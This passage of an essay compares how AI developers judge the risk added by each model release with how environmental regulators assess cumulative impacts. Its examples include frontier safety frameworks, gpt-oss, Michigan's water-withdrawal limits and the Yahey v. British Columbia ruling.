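Some people reject this reasoning entirely. One online critic compares a developer to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If the laboratory's staff learn that another laboratory is just as careless, they have no better excuse for carrying on. The critic objects more to making this way of deciding an accepted policy than to any one company's decision, and thinks companies should instead agree not to take the risk at all.

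The critic also argued that, because there are between three and ten leading developers, one developer should add between a third and a tenth of the total risk. If the total is a serious chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is still far too much.

A reader replied with an invented example in which the addition was much smaller than that. Three developers are trying to build AI capable of killing everyone. Each has an 80% chance of succeeding, and whichever gets there first decides the outcome. That developer has a 10% chance of having made its system safe enough to protect humanity from the others. The chance that at least one succeeds, multiplied by the 90% chance that the first system is unsafe, gives the chance of catastrophe:

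(1 − 0.2^*n*) × 0.9

| Developers (*n*) | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to a risk of 86.4%, far less than a third of the total. The critic conceded that the original arithmetic had been too simple, because several developers could each cause the same catastrophe alone. The arithmetic works better when the risks are small. With three independent risks of 1% each, the total is 2.97%, and the third adds 0.98 points, about a third. The critic added that developers' risks are correlated because they all use similar technology, which is another reason one more developer may add less than its share.

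The reply corrects the arithmetic, but it doesn't make the third developer's conduct acceptable. The person who made it called the scenario terrible and agreed that the calculation leaves out the possibility of cooperation. Each of the three developers can equally say that the risk would fall by only 2.88 percentage points if it alone withdrew, but if all three withdrew, the risk would fall by 89.28 points. The 2.88-point figure is correct for one company deciding alone, but it understates how much anyone who can influence all three could reduce the risk.

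In this example, even the first developer would take a 72% chance of destroying itself along with everyone else. The critic pointed out that selfish developers who understood this would want to stop if they could trust each other to stop too. With fraud, however, the victims bear most of the loss and developers get most of the benefit, so agreement among developers is less likely to solve the problem for diffuse harms such as this, even if all of them understand the total harm.

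### Refusing one release cannot undo the others

The best argument for judging a release by the risk it adds is that refusing it leaves every earlier model in circulation. If the total risk is already too high, refusing one more model penalizes its developer and may not protect anyone.

This argument is right when the new model is a true substitute, but it becomes weaker the more the model adds. In the table with the 10% rule, the twentieth release raises the risk by 61 points, from 612 to 673, whereas the first added 10 points, even though both are 10% increases. Refusing the twentieth would not repair the damage from the other nineteen, but it would prevent about six times as much harm as refusing the first would have prevented directly.

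Under a moving baseline, each model that passes also increases the amount the next one may add. If the regulator had refused any one of the twenty models, and each of the others had still added 10% to the existing level, the final level would have been 612 instead of 673. An assessor who counts only the 10 points the first model added would therefore miss most of the effect of refusing it.

A dangerous release by one company can also trigger the clauses that let its rivals relax their safeguards, in which case the release adds more risk than its own users create. The defence therefore holds only if the assessor has considered what rivals will do as well as what they have already done. Sometimes this favours release, such as when a rival is going to publish an equivalent model next month anyway and a refusal would delay the risk by only a month.

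Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument in its current policy. It argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. This could make the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

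The argument depends on the careful company being more careful than others and having enough influence to matter. Every developer has an interest in believing both about itself, and outsiders can't easily check. The argument also supports continuing to develop models more strongly than it supports publishing their weights, because a company can stay at the forefront of research while keeping a particular model closed. A company whose business or influence depends on open releases would give up more by doing so.

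Anthropic and its critics agree that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. Anthropic concludes from this that it cannot promise to control that risk alone, and recommends that third parties oversee all the relevant developers. A critic could accept this and still object that a company leaves a gap if it gives up its own promise before such oversight exists.

### What one release changes, and what total is tolerable

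Much of the dispute comes from using one number to answer two questions. Marginal risk against a moving baseline estimates how much one release would change the total risk. Whether the public should accept the resulting total is a separate judgement that depends on the absolute risk, the benefits and who bears the harm.

A release may add considerable risk and still be worth it for the benefits if the total remains low. When the total is already intolerable, a release may add almost nothing to it. Refusing that release would do little good, but approving it should not count as evidence that the situation is safe. The intolerable total is a reason to take other action, such as improving defences or restricting more capable models that developers have not yet published.

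Companies have concentrated on comparing models partly because this is easier than estimating total risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody can reliably estimate their absolute probability, but companies can give two models the same test. Because the total is hard to measure, it is reasonable to give a range or use a cautious substitute, but the difference between two models is not a suitable one because it doesn't measure the total.

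Few companies have stated how much total risk they would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit would make any weakening of standards visible, because people could compare later decisions with it. They also warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

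A company's stated tolerance would not settle how much total risk is acceptable, because the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that deciding which risks are worth the benefits requires public debate and suitable institutions. Meanwhile, its members can publish their own limits, which would at least give people something specific to debate.

OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss shows how a developer can address both questions, if only roughly. Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because the company could not meaningfully intervene after publishing the weights. They also compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed o3, which gives some idea of how close gpt-oss came to the "High" level, a threshold that doesn't change when a competitor releases a model.

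The team's warning about a series of releases also concerns that line, which open models could reach "even without any clear step change improvements". OpenAI had a commercial interest in finding the marginal risk small, so its warning about the limits of that finding carries some weight. However, the warning is about a possible series of releases, and gpt-oss was only one release.

A capability threshold would catch the sequence of releases that worried the team, provided developers kept to it even when rivals did not. But the number of models just below the threshold could still grow, with each causing some fraud or giving some dangerous advice. To measure those harms, assessors would have to count victims or estimate exposure across all the models.

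Alaga and Chen recommend that developers disclose which baseline they use, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and be ready to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest for open-weight models. Nobody can recall them, so most of the reduction would have to come from outside defences such as payment checks and faster security updates. Many of these take years to put in place, so governments need to start on them before the aggregate risk becomes unacceptable.

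## How do environmental regulators assess cumulative impacts?

Environmental law also began by judging one project at a time. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires a federal agency planning a major action with significant environmental effects, such as building a dam, to write a detailed statement of those effects and of the alternatives. Officials must consider the harm before they decide, but the Act doesn't forbid harmful projects.

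Separate environmental impact statements could still miss the combined harm of many projects. Interim guidelines from 1970 already described the effects of many federal decisions as "individually limited but cumulatively considerable", according to *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a handbook from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act. The council's binding rules of 1978, which shaped US practice until recent legal changes, defined a cumulative impact as the added impact of an action combined with "other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever carries them out. An agency licensing a dam therefore had to consider private and state dams on the same river as well as federal ones.

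The European Community's 1985 directive on environmental assessment introduced project reviews across member states and listed cumulative effects among those a developer should describe. Canada's first federal assessment law, in force from 1995, required every assessment to consider them. The law, as quoted by the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency, covers any cumulative effects "likely to result from the project in combination with other projects or activities". Nelson and Shirley (2022), in *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts*, searched the national laws of 195 countries and found provisions on cumulative effects in 113.

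### The tyranny of small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn gave the underlying problem its best-known name in 1966: "the tyranny of small decisions". One of his examples was the loss of passenger trains to Ithaca, in New York State. *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) recounts that most residents would have preferred to keep the trains, but they travelled by car, bus or plane so often that the service ended. Travellers had chosen how to make each journey, but nobody had asked them whether the train service should continue.

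Odum, an ecologist, saw the same pattern in the loss of wetlands. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half the coastal marsh in Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared through hundreds of separate decisions to convert small tracts. The Florida Everglades lost water as people added canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami one at a time.

Kahn and Odum object to small decisions that add up to a result people would have rejected if asked. Small decisions can also add up to a result people are happy with. For example, a town might knowingly trade its marshes for houses. Odum thinks the public would probably have voted to preserve the New England marshes, but offers no poll to support this, so the example is better evidence that nobody decided on the total than that most people opposed it.

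Divided authority makes it harder for anyone to make decisions about the total impact. The Council on Environmental Quality cites a government review that found the decisions of more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. Odum wanted stronger high-level agencies and planners who study whole systems, but was pessimistic because politicians and scientists gain more from solving specific, short-term problems.

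### Valued components and boundaries

Cumulative impact assessment gives someone the task of estimating the total impact. *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management*, from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), has six steps and the US handbook has eleven, but they involve much the same work.

An ordinary assessment starts from a project and traces its effects, while a cumulative assessment starts from something that is affected, such as the trout in a stream. It starts there because the trout respond to all the silt in the water, wherever it came from. Assessors call the thing affected a valued component. *Cumulative Effects Assessment Practitioners Guide* (Hegmann, Cocklin and colleagues, 1999), written for Canada's federal assessment agency, applies the term to any part of the environment that the developer, the public, scientists or the government considers important.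 People who agree on the science can therefore still disagree about which components to assess.

Most valued components are too broad to measure directly, so assessors also choose indicators. For an oil sands project at Cold Lake in Alberta, the valued components included sport fish and the animals that local people hunted and trapped. Assessors used northern pike as an indicator for the fish, and moose, black bear, lynx and fisher as indicators for the animals. The US handbook advises assessors to "count what counts" and leave out effects that matter little to the decision.

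The valued component largely determines the study area. For river water, the right area is usually the watershed, even if it crosses several counties. For migratory birds, it may include the breeding and wintering grounds as well as the route between them. One project can therefore need several study areas.

A project's impact looks smaller when assessors measure it against a larger area. Hegmann and colleagues describe the assessment of Eagle Terrace, a planned housing development that would remove songbird habitat. The loss was 0.1% of the whole study area and 0.2% of the land that remained undisturbed. For other expected developments, the figures were 7.2% and 17%. Hegmann and colleagues advise assessors to compare a project with other projects in the area as well as with the area itself.

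Assessors must also decide how far to look back and ahead. Some effects long outlast the project, such as acid draining from a closed mine. The Council on Environmental Quality recommends looking beyond the point where a project's own effects become insignificant if those effects could still combine with those of other projects. Looking back is often harder, because records of water quality rarely go back as far as records of forest cover.

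### Which activities count, and what to compare them with

The next task is to list the other activities that affect each valued component, not every activity near the project. In one of the handbook's examples, a developer wants to build a power plant near a stretch of river where trout spawn. An existing mine and some planned logging belong on the list because they would affect the spawning ground, but a nearby farm doesn't because its soil washes into the river further downstream.

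Future activities are the hardest to list. Counting only funded projects misses many that are still at an early stage, while counting every proposal ever made exaggerates the impact. Hegmann and colleagues would always include approved projects, and would add announced or reasonably foreseeable ones if enough is known to estimate their effects. When Shell applied to open its Muskeg River oil sands mine in 1998, it assessed the mine three times: with existing developments, then with approved ones added, and then with every publicly disclosed one added. Regulators could then see how much the result depended on which projects went ahead.

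US air quality rules leave less to judgement. The inventory used to test a new source of pollution includes existing sources, permitted sources that haven't started operating, and sources still waiting for a permit. Analysts model existing sources up to 50 kilometres away.

The assessor also needs a baseline that describes how the component has changed and how it would change without the project. In one example from the Council on Environmental Quality, a fish population has fallen to half its 1950 size. Current activities remove another 2%, the project would increase the population by 5%, and later activities would remove 1%. The project is an improvement compared with today, but the population would still be 48% below its 1950 size.

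This is much like choosing between moving and fixed baselines for AI models. Nelson and Shirley point out that people's choice of a historical baseline shows what condition they want the environment to be in.

### How effects combine

With two activities, a simple model of the total effect is

*E* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *k* *e*₁*e*₂

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the effects each activity would have alone, and *k* describes how they interact. If *k* is zero, the effects are additive. Suppose one project would kill 25% of the trout in a stream and another would kill 10%. If the effects are additive, the two projects together kill 35%. But if the second project kills 10% of the trout that survive the first, *k* is −1 and the total is 32.5%.

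When *k* is positive, the effects are synergistic, meaning that the total is greater than the sum of the separate effects. Fertilizer and warm water entering the same river can together cause algae growth that uses up more oxygen than the two would separately. Fish that a dam's turbines kill or stun attract predators, which then eat more of the other fish. Effects can also be countervailing, making the total smaller than the sum. Sulphate particles in the air offset some of the warming from greenhouse gases, but they also make the air dirtier, so an interaction that helps one valued component may harm another.

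Threshold effects don't fit this formula. A component may show little change as pressure increases and then deteriorate quickly. Wetlands store floodwater, and as some disappear, the rest have to hold more. Losing a hectare may therefore matter much more when half the wetlands are gone than it did at the start.

Effects also accumulate when a second disturbance arrives before the component has recovered from the first. Loggers who cut trees faster than the forest regrows will deplete it, even if every cleared patch would eventually recover. One project can lead to further activity, as when a new road opens a remote valley to hunters and builders.

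To estimate cumulative effects, assessors usually draw a diagram of the links between activities and components, then keep the important links they have data for. They may calculate the results with a numerical model, or use maps to show where effects overlap. If they have too little data for either, they may rate the effects as high, medium or low. The Council on Environmental Quality cites a 1987 review of 90 methods, most of which described cumulative effects well but were poor at quantifying them.

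### Thresholds, mitigation and monitoring

The assessor then compares the combined effect with a threshold, the point beyond which the component's condition becomes unacceptable. Regulators have set many such limits for air and drinking water but few for land and wildlife. Where none exists, Hegmann and colleagues say the assessor can propose one, work one out with experts and the people affected, or report the combined effect and let the authorities judge it.

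A study of Alberta's Highwood River derived a threshold by estimating the minimum flow that the fish, the riverside plants and the river channel each needed, then taking the highest of these figures for each season. In Banff National Park, researchers suggested a limit of 100 people a month for the summer range of grizzly bears. Park managers could apply the limit only in the backcountry, because the number of visitors to the popular areas already far exceeded it. In the popular areas, they tried to provide corridors through which large animals could reach better habitat.

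Experts disagree about what to do when a component is already in poor condition. Hegmann and colleagues note that another pipeline may matter little in an area that many roads already cross, since it would not be an important cause of any collapse in wildlife. They also recognize the opposite argument, that a small addition may push a population beyond recovery. Nelson and Shirley report that courts have treated even relatively small additions to a degraded environment as significant. As with AI releases, the effect of one addition is a separate question from how much total impact is tolerable.

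If the total impact is too high, it has to be reduced, but developers can usually change only their own projects, and the cheapest reductions may be elsewhere. On Ontario's Trent-Severn Waterway, more than 500 outlets discharge stormwater. An assessment of one stretch calculated that urban stormwater contributed only about 0.7% of the phosphorus load. Because refitting old outlets is expensive, the assessors suggested that an equal cut in phosphorus from other sources might achieve more for less money.

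Such arrangements need other people to cooperate. When highway agencies planned a 16-mile road through Pennsylvania's Lackawanna Valley, they expected much of the damage to come from the factories, shops and houses that would follow it. They had no power over that development, so they helped sponsor a land-use plan for the valley. The plan could protect the valley only if local governments adopted the rules it suggested.

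Finally, monitoring shows whether the predictions were right and the remedies worked. Under adaptive management, officials tighten or relax the remedies as results come in. Hegmann and colleagues think it is usually unreasonable to make one developer monitor the effects of everyone else's projects, so a public body or a group of developers has to do it.

### Six withdrawals from one river

Michigan has written much of this method into its water law. Since July 2009, anyone planning to take an average of more than 100,000 gallons (about 380,000 litres) a day has had to first check the effect on nearby streams. The valued component is the community of fish typical of each kind of stream. The state divided its rivers into about 7,000 segments of 11 habitat types (Herbert, 2015, *Considering Aquatic Ecosystems*). For each segment it estimated an "index flow", which is the median flow in the driest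 summer month. Fish are under most stress then because the water is shallow, warm and low in oxygen.

In Michigan, scientists estimated how the fish in each habitat type would respond as the flow fell. The Legislature used these estimates to cap the share of the index flow that users could take. Its *Natural Resources and Environmental Protection Act* requires officials to base their decision on all the withdrawals affecting the same stretch of river.

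In an invented example, a river has an index flow of 1,000 litres per second, and the limit is 10%, or 100 litres per second.

| User | Status | Litres per second | Share of index flow | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large farm | Existing | 30 | 3% | 3% |
| Town | Existing | 25 | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Bottling plant | Existing | 20 | 2% | 7.5% |
| Golf course | Proposed | 15 | 1.5% | 9% |
| Second farm | Foreseeable | 10 | 1% | 10% |
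| Third farm | Foreseeable | 10 | 1% | 11% |

No user takes more than 3%. The golf course is well within the limit on its own, and it still passes when the assessor adds the existing users. But if the two future farms also go ahead, the total reaches 11%, which is over the river's limit.

The third farm would push the total over the limit, although it takes only a third as much as the first. Officials could approve the golf course now and reject the third farm later. They could also ask all six users to take about 9% less, or shrink the golf course to leave room for the farms. The Council on Environmental Quality recognizes that officials may have to choose between a present project and future ones, and calls the problem "generally unexplored".

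The users' combined effect also depends on the season. If the river carries 4,000 litres per second in spring, the six users take less than 3% of it. In a drought that cuts the flow to 600, they would take more than 18%. A limit based on the yearly average flow could therefore let them take too much water during a drought.

Real cases are more complicated because many users pump from wells. Taking a litre from the river reduces its flow by a litre, but pumping a litre from a well may reduce the river's flow by less and may affect several streams. Michigan's online tool estimates these effects from the well's depth, its distance from each stream and the surrounding geology.

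The limit also depends on how many fish people are willing to lose. Hamilton and Seelbach (2011), in *Michigan's Water Withdrawal Assessment Process and Internet Screening Tool*, report that all parties accepted the scientific parts of the process, but that the parts that depended on social values required long discussion and finally a decision by the legislature.

### Assessing a project or a region

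Most cumulative assessments begin when someone asks for permission to build something. The assessor then mainly considers whether the project, together with others, would do significant harm. In Canada, developers have been responsible for this assessment since 1995, as Blakley, Noble and MacLean note in *The Scope and Focus of Cumulative Effects and Regional Assessment*. A developer usually pays consultants to do the work, and officials review the result. In the United States, the federal agency is responsible for the assessment, though permit applicants often pay for much of the work.

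Public officials do most of the shorter reviews of small projects. In the 1990s, US agencies prepared about 45,000 brief assessments in a typical year, compared with 450 full impact statements. Hegmann and colleagues warn that many small projects in one area may cause far more cumulative harm than a single large one. They think project reviews usually can't deal with these "nibbling" effects, because without a regional limit on forest loss, an assessor who knows how much forest is already gone still can't tell whether losing the next few hectares matters.

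A single developer can also find out only so much. The company that opens the first mine in an empty valley can't analyse later mines that nobody has designed, and it has little reason to pay for years of wildlife surveys that would mostly help its successors.

A regional assessment starts with an area and its valued components, often before most of the projects exist. It can take years, but it may produce data and limits that assessors can use for every later project. For Kluane National Park Reserve in the Yukon, assessors identified 86 activities in and around the park that might add to the pressure on wildlife such as grizzly bears and mountain goats. The results helped revise the park's management plan. Government agencies usually lead this work together with companies and local groups, so taxpayers bear much of the cost unless the companies contribute.

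Strategic environmental assessment examines a policy, plan or programme before anyone proposes the individual projects under it. American agencies call the resulting document a programmatic impact statement. The body that makes the plan normally carries out and pays for the assessment. In a strategic assessment of a transport plan, for instance, planners could consider whether a region needs six new highways, while those assessing a single highway project would usually assume that the highway is needed.

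Officials reviewing a single project can also find that they need a wider policy. In Ottawa, the National Capital Commission owns long stretches of riverbank and received occasional requests to build stormwater outlets there. While reviewing one request, its staff saw that the outlets could have a cumulative effect. The commission then adopted a policy for all new outlets, so later assessments could focus on conditions at each site.

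Michigan's system for water withdrawals combines the two approaches. The state built the models and set the limits for every stream, so applicants only enter the details of their own withdrawal. If the risk is low, they can register the withdrawal online and go ahead. State staff examine only the riskier cases, which Hamilton and Seelbach say avoids the cost of reviewing every application individually.

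Regional and strategic assessments are better suited to controlling total impact, but project reviews have more legal force. A developer needs approval before building, whereas a government may be free to ignore a regional study or never commission one. Canada's current Impact Assessment Act provides for both regional assessments and cumulative assessments of projects. Nelson and Shirley find that regional and strategic assessments are still comparatively rare worldwide, so whoever assesses the latest project usually has to estimate the total impact.

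## Why has cumulative impact assessment so often failed?

Laws on assessing cumulative effects have spread faster than useful assessments. *Cumulative effects assessment requirements in selected developed and developing countries*, by Olagunju, Appiah and colleagues, profiles eight countries that had specific legal requirements or showed some progress in practice, so its sample probably leaves out the weakest performers. Even so, the researchers judged Canadian practice deficient at best and sometimes entirely absent. Brazil has required developers to analyse cumulative effects since 1986, but they found no effective treatment of these effects there.

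Noble (2010), in *Cumulative Environmental Effects and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, came to a similar conclusion about Canada. He quotes Duinker and Greig, who suggested in 2006 that continuing with assessments of the usual quality "may be doing more harm than good". A poor assessment could do harm by persuading people that the total effect has been checked when it hasn't.

The published record may make practice look somewhat worse than it is. *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment* (Blakley and Russell, 2019) reviewed 171 academic papers from 2008 to 2018. The most frequent complaint was that people use the term without defining it clearly. But Blakley and Russell note that much good practical work appears only in government and industry reports, which they did not review.

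### Projects too small to assess

Assessors can't detect a build-up of small projects if the rules exempt those projects from assessment. In southwest Saskatchewan, companies drilled about 1,500 gas wells on 1,940 square kilometres of native prairie and sand dunes, an area also crossed by more than 3,000 kilometres of roads and trails. According to Noble, only five proposals there went through a full environmental assessment. All five concluded that the effects would not be significant, and none discussed cumulative effects.

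About 99% of Canada's federal assessments at the time were screenings, the most basic kind, which the government intended for routine work. Someone screening a single access road will usually find, correctly, that it does little damage. In 2009 the government also exempted many of the buildings, roads and water systems it was helping to fund. As many as 2,000 projects may have gone without federal assessment over two years.

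Some large projects also escape assessment. In 2007 Saskatchewan's highways ministry got permission to widen about 110 kilometres of road without any environmental assessment, on condition that it followed guidelines for protecting wetlands. A later study found more than 120 wetlands at least partly inside the construction zone, and another count found 458 within 500 metres of the road, where drainage and other changes might damage them. The guidelines covered how builders should treat each wetland, but nobody had to consider how many wetlands the region could lose.

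Developers can also avoid assessment by splitting a large project into parts that each fall below a size limit. If the law requires an assessment for peat extraction on 50 hectares or more, a company that wants to dig up 120 hectares could apply for three sites of 40 hectares each. Ireland had such a limit until the European Court of Justice ruled against it in 1999. The court said that a limit based on size alone could let every project of one type escape assessment, even if their combined effects were significant, and that countries must not allow developers to get round the law by splitting projects.

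A ban on splitting projects is hard to enforce when the parts have different owners or the developer plans them years apart. It also doesn't cover forty unrelated companies with one small site each.

### Past damage and future projects

Even a full assessment can miss earlier damage if its baseline is reset for each project. If ten mines open one after another in a valley and each kills 5% of the remaining caribou, the tenth mine's assessors will correctly predict a 5% loss but may not mention that more than a third of the original herd was already gone.

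In Yukon, assessors formally treat cumulative impacts as context for a project, not as effects of it, according to *Mining and Impact Assessment* (2026). This makes it easier to approve a mine in an area that earlier mines have damaged. Drukis (2017) investigated why assessors in Yukon's Kluane region rarely examine cumulative effects on wildlife, despite a legal duty to do so. Wind power researchers, whose work Blakley and Russell summarize, attribute part of the problem to a lack of guidance on baselines. Each assessor chooses their own, so two assessments of the same bird population may start from different numbers.

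Assessors can leave out future projects just as easily. Mexico's legal definition of a cumulative impact covers past and present activities but not future ones, although its environment ministry's guidance includes them. British regulations, which follow an EU directive, refer to existing and approved projects. This means assessors don't have to guess which proposals will succeed, but if five developers apply to build wind farms in the same month, each can leave the other four projects out of its assessment.

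In 2002 New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that the cumulative effects of an activity did not include the effects of other activities. Later decisions have cast doubt on how widely that ruling applies, but Olagunju and colleagues report that in many cases assessors still add up only the effects of a single project.

### Missing data and missing limits

A developer who wants to assess cumulative impacts properly may not be able to get the information it needs about other projects. When Cardinal River Coals assessed its planned Cheviot mine in Alberta, it needed to know how other land users were affecting the region, but no formal arrangement gave it access to that information, so it depended on the goodwill of other companies. In Britain, some developers are reluctant to share commercial information that isn't already public.

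Sometimes the data don't exist. Researchers studying the whole basin of Canada's Athabasca River found too few records to properly measure changes in its water. The Yukon study found that assessors' maps left out caribou calving grounds and some entire herds. In 14% to 19% of cases, the assessment board wrongly decided that a project did not overlap with caribou habitat, and all of those projects went ahead. Better maps might have changed some of these decisions.

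Assessors also need to know how much harm is too much. In *Mini review of current practice in the assessment of cumulative environmental effects*, Durning and Broderick (2015) examined the assessments of nine offshore wind farms that Britain approved in 2013 and 2014. They explain that the industry had very few thresholds for judging combined effects, and no clear definition of a "reasonably foreseeable" project. Even an obvious limit may not be respected. Noble cites research showing that the rights to take water from at least one major river in western Canada add up to more than 100% of the supply.

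### Yahey v. British Columbia

The most detailed public record of such failures comes from a lawsuit by the Blueberry River First Nations, who live in northeastern British Columbia and whose ancestors joined Treaty 8 there in 1900. The Crown promised that they would remain as free to hunt and fish as before, but kept the power to "take up" land for purposes such as settlement, mining and logging. Over the following century the province authorized wells, pipelines, roads, logging, farms and hydroelectric works in and around Blueberry's territory. Blueberry claimed that the combined effect of these projects, rather than any single one, had broken the treaty.

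In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Justice Emily Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia first had to establish how much of the 38,000-square-kilometre territory had been affected by development. Analysts mapped every road, well, logged area and similar disturbance, then calculated the share of the territory within 250 or 500 metres of one.

| Data | Within 250 metres of a disturbance | Within 500 metres |
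|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 73% | 84% |
| September 2018 | 85% | 91% |

The 2018 data included more kinds of disturbance, such as trails and recreation sites, so new development may explain only part of the increase.

The province objected that land near a road is not necessarily damaged and that people can still hunt in logged areas. Burke accepted that effects vary but found the distances reasonable because government scientists used similar ones. For comparison, Canada's recovery strategy for woodland caribou limits disturbed habitat to 35%, measured with a 500-metre margin, and even at that level it gives a local herd only a 60% chance of sustaining itself.

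Some of the province's figures understated the change. It said that companies had logged only 11% of the core of the territory in 40 years, but it had calculated this share from a total that included lakes, rivers and mountaintops. Burke concluded that logging, roads, and oil and gas had together probably affected 50% to 75% of the core. In one central area, 9% of the forest was more than 140 years old, while scientists would expect 17% to 33% under natural conditions.

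The province had a tool for cumulative effects. From 2015 its Oil and Gas Commission, which issued drilling permits, added the disturbance from each proposed project to the existing total and compared the result with a threshold. The threshold for old forest was 17%. But the commission averaged old forest over an area of about 8 million hectares, more than twice the size of Blueberry's territory. Dr Rachel Holt, an adviser to Blueberry, testified that one watershed had only about 1% old forest and the tool still rated it "normal". Blueberry's lawyers pointed out that companies could cut down every old tree in the territory without triggering a warning.

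The tool also left out planned future projects and private land, much of which farmers had already cleared. Even when a project exceeded a threshold, the company and the commission only had to gather more information and carry out further reviews. The commission had never refused a permit because of cumulative impacts on Blueberry's treaty rights.

Blueberry could comment on each application, but this gave it little influence over the total. In one week of December 2016, its land office had three staff to handle 45 active applications in the zone closest to its core territory, as well as others further away. Applications also included very little information about later phases. Much as with splitting, a project could therefore turn out much larger than it had first seemed, with less consultation on the later permits.

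Neither of the two agencies involved took full responsibility for protecting treaty rights. The Ministry of Energy and Mines sold companies the rights to explore for oil and gas, and relied largely on the commission to protect treaty rights when the commission issued permits. The commission treated the sale of exploration rights as a sign that the government considered the area suitable for development. Its staff also believed that they couldn't refuse a permit on treaty grounds without approval from a higher authority. In forestry, officials asked companies to log more in the outlying parts of the region, but the companies didn't. The core had 56% of the harvestable land but had supplied 87% of the historical harvest.

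The province had known about these weaknesses for years. It began developing a framework for cumulative effects around 2010. In 2015 its Auditor General found that the forests ministry wasn't managing these effects well and that few thresholds existed. The province replied that it would finish its first assessments, covering forests, water, grizzly bears and moose, by that autumn. By the summer of 2020 it had completed only the one on grizzly bears, and an official who tried to use that assessment to set a logging limit found it hard to apply. The framework set no thresholds and created no new legal duties.

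Burke ruled that the province had breached the treaty by permitting so much development that Blueberry no longer had enough suitable land to exercise its rights meaningfully. She found that disturbance on this scale was "fundamentally not what was agreed to at Treaty" (West Coast Environmental Law, 2021). She declared that the province could not keep authorizing activities that breached the treaty, but suspended this part of the ruling for six months so the two sides could negotiate.

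Existing approvals stayed in force, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *BC Supreme Court Rules Cumulative Effects of Industrial Development Infringe Treaty Rights*. But future permits were worth a great deal. Hamilton and Ettinger (2021) note that the territory lies above gas reserves that underpin a $40 billion export project.

In January 2023 the province and Blueberry signed an agreement that restricts new disturbance and pays for restoration. The Oil and Gas Commission had estimated that restoring only the strips cleared by exploration crews across northeastern British Columbia would cost about $500 million, and the province doesn't count such strips as restored for at least 35 years. *Regulation and Litigation of Cumulative Effects Post-Yahey* says it is too early to judge the agreement. It also reports that Indigenous groups elsewhere in Canada have filed almost identical claims.

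Olszynski (2024), in *What a Ground-breaking Legal Victory Means for Regional Assessment in Canada*, thinks the judge's criticisms apply to most of the country's regulators, based on his 15 years of practice and research, though he acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal. The remedy may be harder to apply elsewhere, because Blueberry had a constitutionally protected right that cumulative harm could infringe. A town whose river has slowly become polluted may have no comparable claim.

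### Recent changes in US law

American agencies have had more freedom to leave out cumulative effects since April 2025, when the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all its rules under the National Environmental Policy Act, including the definition of cumulative effects. The council confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026. It had previously deleted the definition in 2020 and restored it in 2022. The Act still requires agencies to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of their proposed actions, but each agency now decides how to do this under its own procedures.

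In May 2025, the Supreme Court also gave agencies more discretion in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case was about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railways had produced a statement of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court overturned the approval, partly because the board had not fully examined the effects of drilling and refining that the railway might encourage.

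The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. The majority held that the board did not have to assess the effects of separate drilling and refining projects, and that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about the scope of an assessment. An agency must still consider its own project's later or distant effects, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downstream.

The case was about activity that one project might bring about, not the combined pressure of many projects on one river or herd. But its reasoning will also make it harder for opponents to persuade a court that an agency acted unlawfully by leaving out neighbouring projects. The decision does not stop agencies from choosing to assess cumulative effects.

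### The case for assessing one project at a time

The Supreme Court's reasoning has a practical basis. A railway regulator can't close an oil well or set a refinery's emission limits, so a long study of both may cost a great deal without affecting any decision the regulator can make. Developers have a similar complaint. Cardinal River Coals objected that many of the pressures on the region around its mine had other causes, and Noble considers this objection valid. He still thinks developers should consider the regional setting, but he wants public bodies to take the lead.

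Supporters of shorter reviews also argue that assessment delays useful projects. Noble replies that the delays come less from the assessments than from planning systems that can't use the findings. He gives no figures, and writing a 3,600-page assessment takes time.

Another argument is that someone else should assess the total. Hegmann and Yarranton, two practitioners cited by Blakley and Russell, suggest that once a region has a strategic plan, a project that fits the plan shouldn't need its own cumulative assessment. Similarly, according to openparliament.ca, a witness discussing Canada's law told a parliamentary committee that regional assessments were the best place to study cumulative effects, and that the minister could bring a small project under the law if it had unusual potential for harm.

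This division of work makes sense if the regional assessment is done and affects decisions. In Canada, however, the minister decides whether to commission one, and Olagunju and colleagues observe that the law gives no guidance on how its results should affect later projects. Being able to add an unusually harmful small project also doesn't help when the harm comes from a thousand ordinary ones.

### Assessments that made a difference

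Cumulative assessment has sometimes changed a decision. In 2017 New Zealand's Environment Court refused permission for a gravel quarry near Christchurch, mainly because it and the existing quarries would together have a significant effect on local residents. In Canada's Northwest Territories, assessors recommended rejecting four uranium exploration projects, largely because of cumulative cultural impacts on a place of spiritual importance. Each project was small, but the assessors took likely future development into account. Both cases involved a limited area and people who could explain what they stood to lose.

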